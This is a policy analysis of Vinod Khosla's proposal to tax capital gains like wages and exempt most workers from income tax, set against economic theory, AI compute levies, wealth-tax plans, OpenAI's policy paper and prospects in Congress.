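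Atkinson and Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, a government can redistribute the same amount while distorting people's choices less if it uses a progressive tax on earnings instead of taxing capital. The main condition is that how much people work doesn't affect which goods they prefer, or whether they prefer to spend now or later. The argument also works best when some people are richer because they can earn more. A tax on earnings does little about wealth from inheritance or early shares in an AI company.

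In the mid-1980s, Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd reached an even stronger conclusion, that the best tax on capital eventually falls to zero. One common explanation is that the tax penalizes savers more the longer they wait to spend. In the example above, it takes 17% of what the saver could spend after ten years, 44% after 30 years and 68% after 60 years. Even in Judd's main model, where workers save nothing and capitalists own all the capital, a government that wanted to help workers would eventually stop taxing capital.

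*Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (Straub and Werning, 2020) shows that that conclusion doesn't follow from their own models. The answer depends on how savers respond when they expect a higher tax. Some save less because they will keep less of the return, while others save more to maintain their future standard of living.

If people respond to an announced future tax increase by saving more now, the extra saving raises wages and tax revenue for a long time, so the best tax on capital rises over time. In an extreme version of Judd's model, where the government has no other spending and cares only about workers, it approaches 100% of wealth. If people instead save less, the best tax falls to zero, but this can take centuries. In Chamley's model, a government with large debts may do best to tax capital at the highest allowed rate forever, because this keeps taxes on work lower.

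The theoretical results that support a zero or very high long-run tax rate on capital are not a useful guide to tax rates in 2030. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, argues that both results come from an oddity in the mathematics of infinity and matter little for real policy.

### Ordinary returns and windfalls

The harm from taxing capital depends on the kind of return the owner earns. The normal return is the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, given its risk. Economists call anything above it a rent, or excess profit.

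Taxing profit beyond the minimum investors require doesn't discourage the investment. Suppose investors will build a data center only if they can keep at least $8 million a year. If they expect it to earn exactly $8 million, any tax on that return will stop them. If they expect $30 million, a 40% tax leaves them $18 million, so they still build it.

AI could raise both kinds of return. The normal return might rise while chips and data centers are in short supply, then fall as companies build more of them. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model both stages for the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. If the amount of capital can't grow, automation raises the yearly cost of renting it from 15.8% of its value to about 17%. If investors can supply as much as companies want, the cost doesn't rise.

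Excess profits last longer where competitors can't catch up. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, think a few companies might dominate AI and earn large excess profits. Their 2026 paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, also lists resources that companies can't easily reproduce, such as land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and unique data.

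A capital gains tax applies the same rate to a retiree's ordinary return and an early OpenAI investor's windfall. Some apparent windfalls also compensate investors for risk. If a venture fund makes ten investments of $50 million and nine fail completely, the tenth has to return $500 million for the fund to break even.

A well-designed tax on companies separates the two kinds of return better. If a company can immediately deduct the full cost of a $100 investment, the government in effect pays $21 of the cost and takes 21% of the earnings. An investment that was just worthwhile without the tax is still just worthwhile with it, but the government gets a share of any excess profit. US law already allows this deduction for equipment. But many companies can also deduct interest, which can turn the tax on a debt-funded investment into a subsidy. Limiting the interest deduction would target AI profits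 better than a higher capital gains rate.

Korinek and Lockwood's work also offers Khosla some support. They find that if the government can't tell excess profits from normal returns and can't raise consumption taxes further, the best tax on capital is higher than it would be without excess profits. It is higher still if only a few people own the assets that produce those profits.

### Does the tax system favor machines over workers?

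US taxes do favor machines over workers, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, but mainly because of rules that Khosla's plan would leave alone. They estimated how much tax actually falls on labor and on software and equipment, then calculated the rates that would make people best off:

| | Estimated tax | Best rate in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 25.5% to 33.5% | 18.2% |
| Software and equipment | About 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s, 5% after the 2017 tax law | 26.7% |

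"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" models how labor and capital should be taxed. In the model, the one that people would cut back more in response to tax should have the lower rate. The paper treats labor and capital as about equally responsive, but other problems in the job market already keep employment too low, so labor should be taxed less. Moving to the best rates would raise employment by 4.0% and the labor share of income by 0.8 percentage points. The overall benefit would be small, equivalent to a 0.38% increase in consumption.

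About half of the fall in taxes on software and equipment came from more generous deductions for companies. Raising shareholders' tax rate would not change those deductions or make machines more expensive relative to workers. If automating a job would raise a company's profit from $8 million to $10 million, a 40% tax would leave $4.8 million without automation and $6 million with it, so automating would still be more profitable. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that, for this reason, a proportional tax on profits does not change the decision to automate.

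Acemoglu and colleagues would instead tax automation where machines are only slightly cheaper than workers. In their model, people can gain even if the government also slightly cuts the general tax on capital, because companies would still use plenty of machines for jobs that machines do much better.

More machines don't always mean fewer jobs, however. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of larger immediate tax deductions for equipment, which found that employment rose 2% more in counties that benefited more, with no change in wages. The study predates AI that can do long office tasks, so its findings may not apply to AI agents.

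### What models of advanced AI recommend

Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption first, even in an economy where AI does most of the work. They start by calculating the most that a tax on work could raise, as a share of the economy's output:

Maximum revenue = s / (1 + e × s)

Here, s is labor's share of income, and e measures how much more people work when their take-home pay rises. If e is 0.5, the maximum is 40% of output when labor receives half of all income. It falls to 18% when labor receives a fifth, and to 5% when labor receives a twentieth.

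A steady tax on consumption would reach people whose income comes from wealth, though rich people who spend little would pay little tax. It works like a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, and it doesn't penalize people for waiting to spend. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that a 37.5% rate would raise as much as all current US taxes. At that rate, a founder who borrowed $20 million against shares and spent it all would pay about $5.5 million in tax. Today, the founder would owe no income tax on the loan.

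They recommend taxing normal returns only if something limits how much a consumption tax can raise, such as evasion. The United States has no national sales tax or value-added tax, so the exception may apply there. Their proof that everyone could gain from ending taxes on normal returns also assumes that people can borrow freely and that their earning ability doesn't change.

Their advice changes if AI systems come to own most capital and use much of what they produce for their own purposes. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy, and the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best rate is about 4% a year, though it depends on how much people prefer to consume now rather than later.

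Other models reach different conclusions about taxing capital, partly because they use different measures of success. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) looks for the tax rates that maximize overall welfare in an American economy where automation displaces unskilled workers. In the April version, the best tax rate on capital income was zero because the harm to investment outweighed the benefit of redistribution. The July version supports a small tax on capital income but still no tax on robots.

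By contrast, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer asked in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* which taxes workers would choose by majority vote. They found that workers would tax capital more than labor in the long run and use the money for a partial basic income. This is close to Khosla's political argument, although he would pay displaced workers first.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a special tax on AI becomes worthwhile once AI makes office workers consider switching to manual jobs.

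### The Tax Foundation's reply

Bunn, the Tax Foundation's president, and Muresiano, an analyst there, argued in June that AI doesn't justify a new approach to taxes. They mention Khosla only as a supporter of "drastic tax cuts on workers" and don't discuss his capital gains plan. But they favor simple rules, low rates, a broad tax base and no penalties for investment, and those principles apply to his plan too.

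They think the division of income between workers and owners stayed roughly stable over the past century, despite many labor-saving inventions. American employers hired about 63 million people in 2025, and about as many left their jobs, so layoff announcements alone make the job market look worse than it is. AI might also give people more free time, for example through a four-day week without a matching pay cut.

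The claim about stable income shares is the weakest part of this argument. Bunn and Muresiano use income after depreciation, which makes the shares look steadier, but the usual measures of the labor share have fallen considerably since 2000. Past inventions also couldn't do most kinds of work at once. A four-day week at nearly full pay would require employers to share the savings with workers they might be able to replace.

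Bunn and Muresiano's historical argument about taxes is stronger. The early United States relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods because officials could easily collect them at ports and distilleries. Better technology later made it possible to tax income and consumption broadly. They argue that special taxes on AI tokens or computing would reverse this progress and discourage companies from using AI.

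Bunn and Muresiano expect existing taxes to collect some of AI's gains. AI companies' share prices have risen far ahead of their taxable profits, but investors who sell will owe capital gains tax. Data centers also pay property tax, which helped Loudoun County, Virginia, lower residents' taxes in 2025. They oppose special tax breaks for data centers and want any unexpected revenue used prudently, given the size of federal deficits.

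Khosla's plan follows some of these principles and breaks others. Taxing wages and capital gains at one rate would be simpler than using two, and ending a tax break would broaden the base. But the plan would also raise the tax on investment, and exempting most taxpayers would narrow the base. Founders who never sell their shares never owe capital gains tax on them, which is a reason to doubt Bunn and Muresiano's confidence in existing taxes.

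### Who would pay the higher tax?

A higher rate on individuals' gains would miss many owners of AI companies. The table follows the $79 left from $100 of profit after corporate tax, assuming that it all becomes a gain on the company's shares:

| Owner of the shares | Tax on the gain today | Tax at ordinary rates |
|---|---|---|
| Top-bracket American who sells | $18.80 | $32.23 |
| American who holds until death | $0 | $0 |
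| Another US company that sells | $16.59 | $16.59 |
| Pension fund | $0 | $0 |
| Private foundation that sells | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Foreign investor who sells | $0 | $0 |

Companies already pay the same 21% rate on gains as on other profits, so Khosla's change would not affect a technology company that owns part of an AI startup. Pension funds are exempt, although retirees usually owe ordinary income tax on their pensions. The United States generally doesn't tax foreigners' gains on American shares.

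Bastani and colleagues estimate that if automation raised the EU's output by 12%, its budget deficits would increase by 0.9% of output, assuming public services grow with demand. The main reason is that income would move from labor, which EU countries tax at about 37%, to capital, which they tax at about 20%.

If foreigners owned all the additional capital and EU countries taxed only their own residents' capital income, deficits would increase by 2.9% of output. If the countries instead taxed capital income where companies used the capital, deficits would increase by only 0.8% of output. Foreign ownership is a smaller risk for the United States because many leading AI companies are American, but foreign shareholders still wouldn't pay a tax on American shareholders.

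The corporate tax reaches all of these owners. Raising its rate by one percentage point would take another $1 from every $100 of taxable profit. Workers would bear some of the cost, since about 35% of corporate tax changes fall on them, according to one study that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. The tax would raise little at first from AI companies with large deductions or no profits.

The government could avoid both problems by owning shares itself. Korinek and Lockwood favor public stakes in AI companies partly because such stakes don't discourage investment the way a tax on normal returns does. Khosla's proposed sovereign wealth fund would own shares, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal for taxes that would give the public part-ownership of AI companies. The public would then benefit when the shares rose in value, even if the other owners never sold.

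## How does it compare with rival plans, and could it become law?

Khosla's plan has little chance of becoming law before 2029. No 2028 presidential candidate appears to have adopted it, and the Trump administration is considering a cut in the tax that Khosla wants to raise. Most of the other prominent plans of 2026 would tax billionaires' wealth or AI itself:

| Plan | What it would tax | Who would get the money | Estimate |
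|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla's June plan | Capital gains, at the same rates as wages | Displaced workers, then people earning less than $75,000 | $400 billion a year according to Khosla, but more likely $20 billion to $160 billion |
| Khosla's AI levy, after 2030 | AI computing, and revenue from robots that replace workers | Unemployed people first | $150 billion to $200 billion a year within five years, according to Khosla |
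| OpenAI's April paper | Corporate income, capital gains and automated labor, with less tax on pay | All citizens, through a public wealth fund, and displaced workers | No corporate tax rate given |
| Sanders and Khanna | Billionaires' wealth, at 5% a year | Households earning up to $150,000, plus health care, housing, child care and teachers' pay | $4.4 trillion over ten years, according to the sponsors |
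| California's Proposition 40 | Billionaires' wealth, at 5% once | Mostly health care | $100 billion in total, according to the union behind it |
| Jeff Bezos | Nothing new | The lower-earning half of taxpayers | Costs about $70 billion a year, based on 2023 taxes |

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper on April 6, a month after Khosla's Fortune interview. The paper proposed relying less on taxes on pay and more on taxes on corporate income and capital gains, Lichtenberg reports. It also suggested a levy on automated labor. OpenAI's reason, which is close to Khosla's, is that the wage taxes that support programs such as Social Security could collapse if AI replaces workers.

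The headline of Lichtenberg's article attributes "no income tax for most Americans" to both Khosla and OpenAI's Sam Altman, but the article attributes the exemption only to Khosla. The higher corporate taxes in OpenAI's plan would also affect the shareholders who would avoid Khosla's increase. OpenAI didn't name a corporate tax rate, so nobody can calculate how much its plan would raise.

The public wealth fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens, with AI companies supplying part of the initial money. It would have to be enormous to replace much income. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, it would need $6.75 trillion, more than four-fifths of the combined wealth of all American billionaires, to give each of about 270 million adults $1,000 a year.

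OpenAI also wants benefits to expand automatically when job losses from AI pass a preset level, so workers wouldn't have to wait for Congress. This would work only if the government could measure those losses. The unemployment rate would be a more reliable trigger than employers' layoff announcements.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked for faster construction of the electrical grid, which would help power the company's data centers. OpenAI invited comments on the paper and had received more than 400 by June 9, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

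### How would a tax on AI computing work?

The government could collect a computing tax when a company buys chips, rents computing power, or pays for an AI model's output, which providers usually price by the token. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a report for a policy group at Vanderbilt University, lists each as a separate tax. Data center operators and chip importers would pay a chip tax, and AI companies and their business customers would pay a token tax.

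The tax's main attraction is that AI companies would owe it even if they made no profit. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. Several of their suppliers and competitors are very profitable but claim large deductions. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

A 20% levy would replace only part of the tax lost when AI takes over a job. Suppose a company replaces a single worker earning $80,000 with an AI service that costs $10,000 a year, and the worker finds no other job. The table assumes that the company pays the full 21% corporate tax on what it saves and that the AI provider makes no taxable profit:

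| | Worker | AI, no levy | AI, 20% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | $86,120 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Payroll tax | $12,240 | $0 | $0 |
| Worker's income tax | $8,770 | $0 | $0 |
| AI levy | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Corporate tax on the saving | $0 | $15,985 | $15,565 |
| **Total federal tax** | **$21,010** | **$15,985** | **$17,565** |

The levy would have to be about 64% to make up the whole loss. It would also raise less as AI got cheaper. If the price of the same service fell to $2,000, a 20% levy would bring in only $400. Khosla forecasts that the levy will raise $150 billion to $200 billion a year. At 20%, that would require $750 billion to $1 trillion of taxable sales, equal to 5% to 7% of everything American workers earn. Sales that large are hard to reconcile with his expectation that AI will do nearly all work for almost nothing.

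The levy would not save the worker's job either, because $12,000 is still far less than $86,120. It could save jobs where AI is only slightly cheaper than a person, which are the jobs where Acemoglu and colleagues would tax automation.

Tokens are also awkward to tax. A fixed charge of $1 per million tokens would triple the price of a model that costs 50 cents per million but add only 5% to the price of one that costs $20. Companies could also owe less by redesigning their models to split text into fewer, longer tokens. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid both problems, and Khosla may mean this by his 20%.

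But some AI use has no price. A bank that runs a free model on its own chips, for example, doesn't buy any tokens. If only purchased tokens were taxed, large companies would have a reason to run their own AI, while small ones would keep paying the levy. The government could tax chips instead, which would be easier to enforce because few companies sell advanced chips. But a chip tax would also fall on weather forecasting and medical research, and companies could avoid it by renting chips in another country.

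A computing tax also can't distinguish AI that replaces a worker from AI that helps one. A hospital would pay the same tax on a scan-reading system whether it dismissed its radiologists or let them see more patients. Khosla's proposed tax on robots would apply only to those "that replace workers", so officials would have to decide which robots qualify, much as they would have to decide which layoffs AI caused. These problems help explain why the Tax Foundation prefers broad taxes to special taxes on AI.

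### Taxing billionaires' wealth every year

A wealth tax would reach founders who never sell their shares. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna want to tax billionaires 5% of their net worth every year. *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act* counts 938 billionaires with a combined $8.2 trillion and estimates that the tax would raise $4.4 trillion over ten years. Sanders and Khanna's summary doesn't identify who made the estimate.

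The $4.4 trillion estimate is plausible if billionaires can't avoid the tax. In the first year, a 5% tax on $8.2 trillion would raise $410 billion. It would raise $4.4 trillion over the decade if the fortunes grew by about 7% a year before the tax. By the sponsors' figures, billionaires' wealth has grown by about 15% a year over the past six years. At that pace the tax would raise more than $6 trillion, so it could still raise $4.4 trillion with slower growth or some avoidance.

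Collecting it would be harder than collecting a tax on asset sales. Publicly traded shares have known prices, but the government would have to value private companies, art and land every year, and owners would argue for low values. Founders with little cash might have to sell shares to pay. The Supreme Court might also reject the tax.

Sanders and Khanna would spend nearly all the revenue. The best-known item is a $3,000 payment to each adult and child in households earning up to $150,000, which would cost $959 billion. That is enough to pay about 320 million people once, so the payment appears to be one-time rather than yearly. The sponsors would use another $1.1 trillion to reverse recent cuts to health programs, and most of the rest for housing, child care and care for older people.

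A displaced worker with two children and no income would receive $9,000 from the payment but nothing from Khosla's March exemption. Under Khosla's June plan, the same worker might get much more, but only after proving that AI had affected their job.

### Why did Khosla oppose California's tax?

California's Proposition 40 would have charged residents worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5% of their wealth, payable over five years. Khosla objected that billionaires would leave and stop paying the state's income tax. According to Lichtenberg, he compared accepting that loss in exchange for a single payment to an addict's behavior. He also predicted that people would leave even if the measure failed, because they would expect another one.

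A federal tax is much harder to escape by moving than a state tax. A billionaire who leaves California for Texas stops paying California income tax on most new income but still owes the full federal tax. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and wealthy people who give up citizenship generally owe tax on their unrealized gains. Khosla can therefore oppose a state wealth tax and support a higher federal tax without contradicting himself.

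Whether he was right about California depends on how many billionaires would have left. The union behind the measure, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, expected it to raise $100 billion. If departures had cost the state $5 billion a year, the losses would have taken 20 years to reach that amount, ignoring interest. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya estimated that more than $1 trillion of billionaires' wealth had left the state during the campaign. California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office thought some billionaires would likely leave, according to ABC News' *Gavin Newsom proposes national 'billionaires' tax' after opposing state's wealth tax initiative* (2026).

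Khosla also had a lot of money at stake, because Proposition 40 would have cost him about $575 million of his $11.5 billion fortune. His own plan would cost him nothing if he never sold, and an extra $170,000 for each $1 million of long-term gains he realized. He would have to realize about $3.4 billion in gains before it cost him as much as Proposition 40.

Voters rejected Proposition 40 in November by 52.8% to 47.2%. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Governor Gavin Newsom and some of his Democratic allies, including the California Teachers Association, opposed the measure. In June, the union had offered to reduce the rate to 2% but couldn't reach a deal with Newsom.

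California voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bars the state from taxing people's financial assets. Only another ballot measure can undo it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The union has said it will try again in 2028. Neither result restricts what Congress can do.

### Bezos and the nurse in Queens

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, wants the bottom half of earners to pay no federal income tax. He argues that they pay only 3% of the total, so the government would lose little revenue. Fore (2026), in *Jeff Bezos wants the bottom half of earners to pay zero income tax*, reports that Bezos plans to promote the idea to political leaders. Bezos blames wasteful government spending, and says that doubling his own taxes wouldn't help a teacher in Queens. That implies paying for the exemption with spending cuts, though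 he hasn't listed any.

Bezos asked why a nurse in Queens who earns $75,000 should pay more than $1,000 a month in taxes, but his proposed exemption would remove only part of that. A single nurse with those wages and no children owes $7,670 in federal income tax in 2026, or $639 a month. The total exceeds $1,000 only after adding other taxes, such as $478 a month in payroll tax, which the exemption would leave in place.

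The nurse also earns too much to qualify, since the cutoff for the bottom half was about $54,000 in 2023. The nurse would also narrowly miss Khosla's June refund, but would save the full $7,670 under his March exemption.

Bezos's exemption would cost about $70 billion a year, compared with $300 billion to $400 billion for Khosla's March version. Congress could pay for it with a fairly small tax increase, but the average saving would be only $913 per return.

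### Has a presidential candidate adopted the plan?

Khosla hoped that the next presidential campaign would take up his exemption, but no candidate or likely candidate appears to have done so by early December 2026. Newsom, who said in June that he was considering a run, has proposed a federal minimum tax rate for people worth more than $100 million and a return to the corporate tax rates from before the 2017 tax law, when the top rate was 35%. He also wants to rewrite the rules on inheritance, ABC News reported.

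Newsom makes the same argument for federal action as Khosla. He wrote that "Wealth is movable" and that billionaires look for the state with the lowest taxes. Dan Schnur, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the proposal "savvy political positioning" because it lets Newsom oppose the California measure without appearing to oppose taxes on the rich.

Khanna called Newsom a "cheerleader for the billionaire class" for refusing to support the California tax (Bramwell, 2026, *Khanna Lays Into Gavin Newsom's Tax Proposal, Setting Up 2028 Battle Lines*). Prominent Democrats are therefore arguing about how to tax very large fortunes, but Khosla's idea of taxing everyone's gains like wages has played little part in the debate.

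The two halves of Khosla's plan are in separate bills in Congress. Senators Booker and Van Hollen have proposed large income tax cuts, and Senator Markey's Equal Tax Act would tax the capital gains of people with high incomes at ordinary income tax rates. A candidate could combine these proposals without mentioning Khosla.

Senator Cantwell declined to take up the plan when Khosla described it beside her in March. She cited the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which committed nearly $53 billion to making computer chips in the United States, Munis reports, as an example of what Congress does well. But she agreed with Khosla that the government should help ordinary people benefit from AI soon, for instance by giving them health information tools.

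The Senate's rules would make the full exemption difficult to pass even under a sympathetic president. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome opposition. Tax bills can pass with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, but only if they don't increase deficits beyond the period the budget covers, usually ten years. The full exemption would break that rule because it would cost $300 billion to $400 billion a year, and the change meant to pay for it would raise at most $160 billion. To comply, Congress could make the exemption temporary, shrink it, or find more revenue.

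### The White House is considering a tax cut for investors

The Trump administration may instead cut the tax on capital gains by adjusting gains for inflation. In March, Republican lawmakers led by Senators Ted Cruz and Tim Scott asked the Treasury to do this without Congress (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Trump Administration’s proposed capital gains tax cut*). By July, Congress had left the adjustment out of its latest reconciliation bill (Halaschak, 2026, *Conservatives eye using Treasury to index capital gains to inflation*). In August, Trump considered asking Congress to cut capital gains taxes before the midterm elections (Wingrove, 2026, *Trump weighs call for capital gains tax cuts as midterm boost*).

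Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, revived the idea on December 1. He said it was "still alive" and that he had arranged a meeting about it (*NEC Director Kevin Hassett Makes the Case for Ending the Inflation Tax*, 2026, an article by the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, reposted by Nevada News and Views). Officials met on December 4, according to Alaska Native News' *Trump White House Revives Talk of Massive—and Illegal—Tax Cut* (2026). As of December 5, the administration had not announced a decision.

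Hassett mainly argues that taxing gains that come from inflation discourages people from selling assets, and Khosla's higher rate would make this worse. Americans for Tax Reform adds that 74% of the households reporting capital gains for 2022 earned less than $200,000. That figure counts a household with a $500 gain the same as one with a $50 million gain, so it doesn't measure their share of total gains.

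Most of the savings would go to rich people. The Budget Lab at Yale estimates that households in the top 0.1% by income would save an average of about $350,000 if the change covered assets people already own, while the bottom two-fifths would save nothing. Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center warned that the change could reward borrowing. Investors could deduct their full interest payments, including the part that only compensates lenders for inflation, while paying tax only on their gains above inflation.

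It isn't clear that the president has the power to do this. Trump has said, "It can be done directly by me." According to Ehsan, supporters want the Treasury to reinterpret the word "cost" in the tax code to include inflation. A 1992 Justice Department opinion contradicts that reading, so an order would probably face a lawsuit.

An inflation adjustment would also weaken Khosla's plan. If it covered existing assets, it would cost about $95 billion a year at current tax rates. That is most of the $113 billion a year that Khosla's change might raise if investors respond only moderately, and the adjustment would cost even more at ordinary rates. A later administration could try to withdraw it, but by then investors would expect the lower tax and fight to keep it.

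### What do voters want?

Polls show majority support for taxing AI companies. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey for Project 270 in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June survey for Working Families Power, a progressive group, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to support workers.

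These results are encouraging for Khosla's AI levy, but they don't test his main proposal. The June question named an unpopular target and a popular use for the money. A question about taxing a retiree's shares, or about who should pay when investors stop selling, might get a different answer. Support can also shrink during a campaign, especially when opponents have hundreds of millions of dollars to spend.

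In the November elections, voters were more favorable to taxes on high incomes than to taxes on wealth. Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters approved higher rates for people with higher incomes, including 8.4% above $1 million. Even in California, voters extended a tax increase on individual incomes above $371,000. These results are mildly good news for Khosla, because the law treats realized capital gains as income. But campaigns spent much less on the Washington and Colorado measures than on Proposition 40, so spending may partly explain the difference.

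Wealthy opponents would probably spend heavily against a federal increase too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen backed Trump in 2024 after President Biden proposed taxing unrealized gains. Khosla's plan is milder because it would tax gains only when people sell, but it would affect many more investors.

### Why would an AI investor propose this?

Some critics think the AI industry's economic proposals are meant to prevent regulation. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, called OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". In his view, OpenAI offers big ideas to look responsible while it builds as fast as it can. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that many readers doubted OpenAI's motives.

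*OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, in the magazine Noema, was more generous. It warned that technology companies' proposals will probably serve their own interests, but found OpenAI's more ambitious than anything governments had produced and worth taking seriously. A company's motive doesn't determine whether a wealth fund would work, but it does affect what the company leaves out, such as the tax rate it would be willing to pay.

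Leicht was criticizing OpenAI, not Khosla. Khosla's proposal is more specific and would cost him money whenever he sold assets. But he also has a financial reason to calm voters. At the Hill and Valley Forum he said, "The single biggest danger to AI adoption is politics", and predicted that fear of AI would be the biggest issue in the 2028 election. His example was a New York bill that would ban AI from giving medical or legal advice, services he wants AI to provide almost free. New York lawmakers were also considering a halt to permits for new data centers.

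Paying more tax could benefit an AI investor if it prevented strict limits on the technology. An investor whose shares cost almost nothing now keeps 76.2 cents of each dollar from a sale and would keep 59.2 cents at ordinary income tax rates, or 22% less. Limits that cut the shares' value by more than that would cost the investor more than Khosla's tax. Khosla could sincerely want a fairer tax system and also see it as protection for his investments.

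Khosla's silence on stepped-up basis is a better reason for doubt, because that rule would let him avoid the higher tax on any shares he never sells.
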